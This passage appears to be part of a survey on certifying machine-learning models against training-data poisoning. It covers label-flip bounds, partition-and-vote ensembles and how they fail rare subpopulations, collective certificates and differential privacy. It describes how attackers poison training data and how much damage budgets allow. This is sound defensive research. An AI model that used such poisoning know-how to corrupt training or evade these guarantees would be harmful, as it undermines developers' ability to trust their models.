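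The analysis usually adds less than twice the normal training time, but the intervals can become too wide to be useful. The method considers the worst $n$ examples for each weight separately, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all the weights. Larger networks and longer training weaken the guarantee, while larger batches strengthen it. The guarantee applies only to one set of starting weights and one order of the data.

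The experiments therefore used small networks or retrained only the last layers of larger ones. One network had a single hidden layer of 50 units, and another had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units. Sosnin and colleagues first reduced each of the 60,000 MNIST images to 32 numbers. The analysis took seconds, while training 3,000 models for partition-and-vote took about 20 hours. However, partition-and-vote gave stronger guarantees at every attack size.

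In one experiment on a rare group, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network to recognise abnormal eye scans without showing it the rarest condition, drusen. They then retrained its final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, including 3,000 drusen scans that an attacker might have mislabelled. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, a fifth of the drusen scans. The protection depends on having many clean examples of the condition in each batch, which a developer can't arrange for a group that nobody has identified.

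The worst-case damage from poisoning can be computed exactly for very small problems. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* writes the attacker's choices, every training step and the final predictions as one optimisation problem. Solving it finds the worst possible attack and proves that no other attack does more damage. The experiments used a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. If time runs out, the solver still returns a valid bound on the damage. Faster interval-based methods certified nothing on such small datasets.

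Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues built RobustRange, a tool that bounds the minimum number of label flips for linear classifiers and handles much more data. They ran it on 15 datasets with 1,335 to 80,136 training examples. For an upper bound, the tool adds many copies of the test input with the attacker's label, trains a linear classifier and counts the original labels that the classifier gets wrong. For a lower bound, it splits the data into parts, finds the exact minimum for each part and adds up these minimums. A classifier that fits all the data after some number of flips also fits each part, so this sum can't exceed the true minimum.

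The bounds are often very far apart. On a collection of handwritten digits, the upper bound averaged about 11 flips and the lower bound averaged 0.03. The lower bound is presumably so small because a linear classifier can often fit a small part of the data and give the test input either label without any flips. Flipping the labels that the tool chose for the upper bound isn't a reliable attack. When Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues did this and retrained the models, the models gave the attacker's label for only 17% of the digits.

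Even a large lower bound isn't a certificate for most learners, because Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues count the flips needed for a linear classifier to fit *every* label. On noisy data, no linear classifier does so even before an attack. Suppose the best classifier makes 100 training errors, and the best one that gives the test input the attacker's label makes 103. RobustRange's minimum is then 103 flips, but two can be enough. If the attacker changes two labels from the first classifier's prediction to the second's, the first makes 102 errors and the second makes 101, so a learner that minimises training errors would choose the second. For such a learner, the relevant number is the extra loss on clean data that Rose and colleagues measured.

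### A group of 20 among 1,000 models

The harm that partition-and-vote does to rare groups is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 models and a group has 20 training examples. Each example goes to one model, so at most 20 models train on any data from the group. At least 980 models therefore vote on the labels of the group's members without having trained on any examples from it.

If the group resembles others with the same label, those 980 models will probably be right, and the certificate may be large. If its true label differs from that of similar groups, the models will probably be wrong. The vote could then be 980 to 20 for the wrong label, and the prediction would withstand about 480 poisoned examples by Levine and Feizi's formula. The certificate would be valid even though the prediction is wrong. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues distinguish stability from correctness by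 calling a prediction "certified stable" if it can't change and "certified correct" if it is also right.

The rule that protects the method against poisoning also limits the influence of rare groups. Each training example controls at most one of the 1,000 votes, so 20 examples control at most 20 votes, whether they are poisoned or honest. Nearest-neighbour voting has the same limitation. With 5,000 neighbours, at least 4,980 of the votes on a member of a group with 20 training examples come from outside the group.

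Using fewer models helps only up to a point. Suppose a model gets this unusual group right if it has seen at least one member and wrong otherwise. With $k$ models and random assignment, the expected lead of the correct label is

$$k\left(1 - 2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{20}\right).$$

The expected lead is largest with about 12 models, at roughly 8 votes, which is enough to certify a prediction against three or four poisoned examples. With 1,000 models, it is about −960. If a learner could identify the group and took a majority vote over its 20 labels, the attacker would need to add 21 poisoned examples to change the prediction.

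Accuracy on the traffic signs shows a similar effect. There are 43 classes, with an average of about 900 images each. With 50 models, each trained on about 18 images per class and the vote was 89.2% accurate. With 100 models, each trained on about nine and accuracy fell to 55.9%. Labels are even scarcer in the networks of linked items that *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies. Extra training steps that spread labels to similar items generally restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%. But if an attacker could change both labels and links, the data supported only about ten partitions, and almost no predictions were certified against even one change.

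When the images can be trusted and only the labels may be poisoned, a shared representation prevents much of this loss. Levine and Feizi trained 400 models on the traffic signs this way, each with about two labelled images per class, and the models' vote was 95.8% accurate. This is an average over common and rare kinds of sign. A group that the representation doesn't separate from its neighbours would still depend on labels that most of the models aren't trained on.

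### From one input to a whole group

A subpopulation attack targets many inputs and a pointwise certificate covers only one, but the certificates of a group's members together imply a guarantee for the group. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test members correctly, and 60 of those predictions have a certificate of at least 10. No attack with 10 poisoned examples can change any of the 60, so target damage on the 100 members is at most 0.30. Overall certified accuracy can hide a lack of certificates in a small group. If the group makes up 1% of the test set, half of all predictions could have large certificates while none of the group's do.

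This guarantee can be too pessimistic because it lets the attacker choose different poisoned examples for each input. Take three models and three inputs. Models 1 and 2 are right about the first input, models 1 and 3 about the second, and models 2 and 3 about the third. The attacker can change any single prediction by corrupting one well-chosen model, so every certificate is zero. But each model is right about only two inputs, so corrupting one can change at most two predictions. A *collective certificate* uses this fact to guarantee that at least one prediction stays correct.

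This reasoning helps subpopulations less, because members of a group resemble one another and the same models tend to be right about all of them. If models 1 and 2 are right about all three inputs and model 3 is wrong, corrupting model 1 changes every prediction, so the pointwise certificates are not pessimistic at all.

Jia and colleagues' collective certificate, which applies to their fixed-distance classifier, has a similar limitation. It combines test inputs with different predicted labels. Deleting a training example can remove a vote only from inputs predicted to have that example's label, so the attacker must divide the deletions among the labels. The members of a subpopulation usually share a predicted label, so one deletion can count against all of them. Ghitu and Wicker's collective certificate covers several turns of a conversation and assumes that the attacker must keep up the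 change across turns.

Differential privacy covers groups without modification because its definition applies to every set of models. Let $S$ be the models that misclassify at least half of a group, and suppose clean training produces one with probability 0.001. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring $\delta$, 39 poisoned examples can't raise that probability above 5%. At $\epsilon = 6.23$, one poisoned example raises the bound above 50%. The guarantee can be strong for a group that is easy to classify, but if the model can learn a group only by memorizing a few examples, the probability of failure is high before any attack.

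Mixed-integer programming can in principle compute the exact worst-case damage to one named group. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues solve for the maximum total number of errors that a single poisoned training set can cause on a chosen set of test inputs. If those inputs are the test members of a subpopulation, the solution gives the largest target damage that any attack within the budget can do to them. However, the solver struggles even with 100 training examples.
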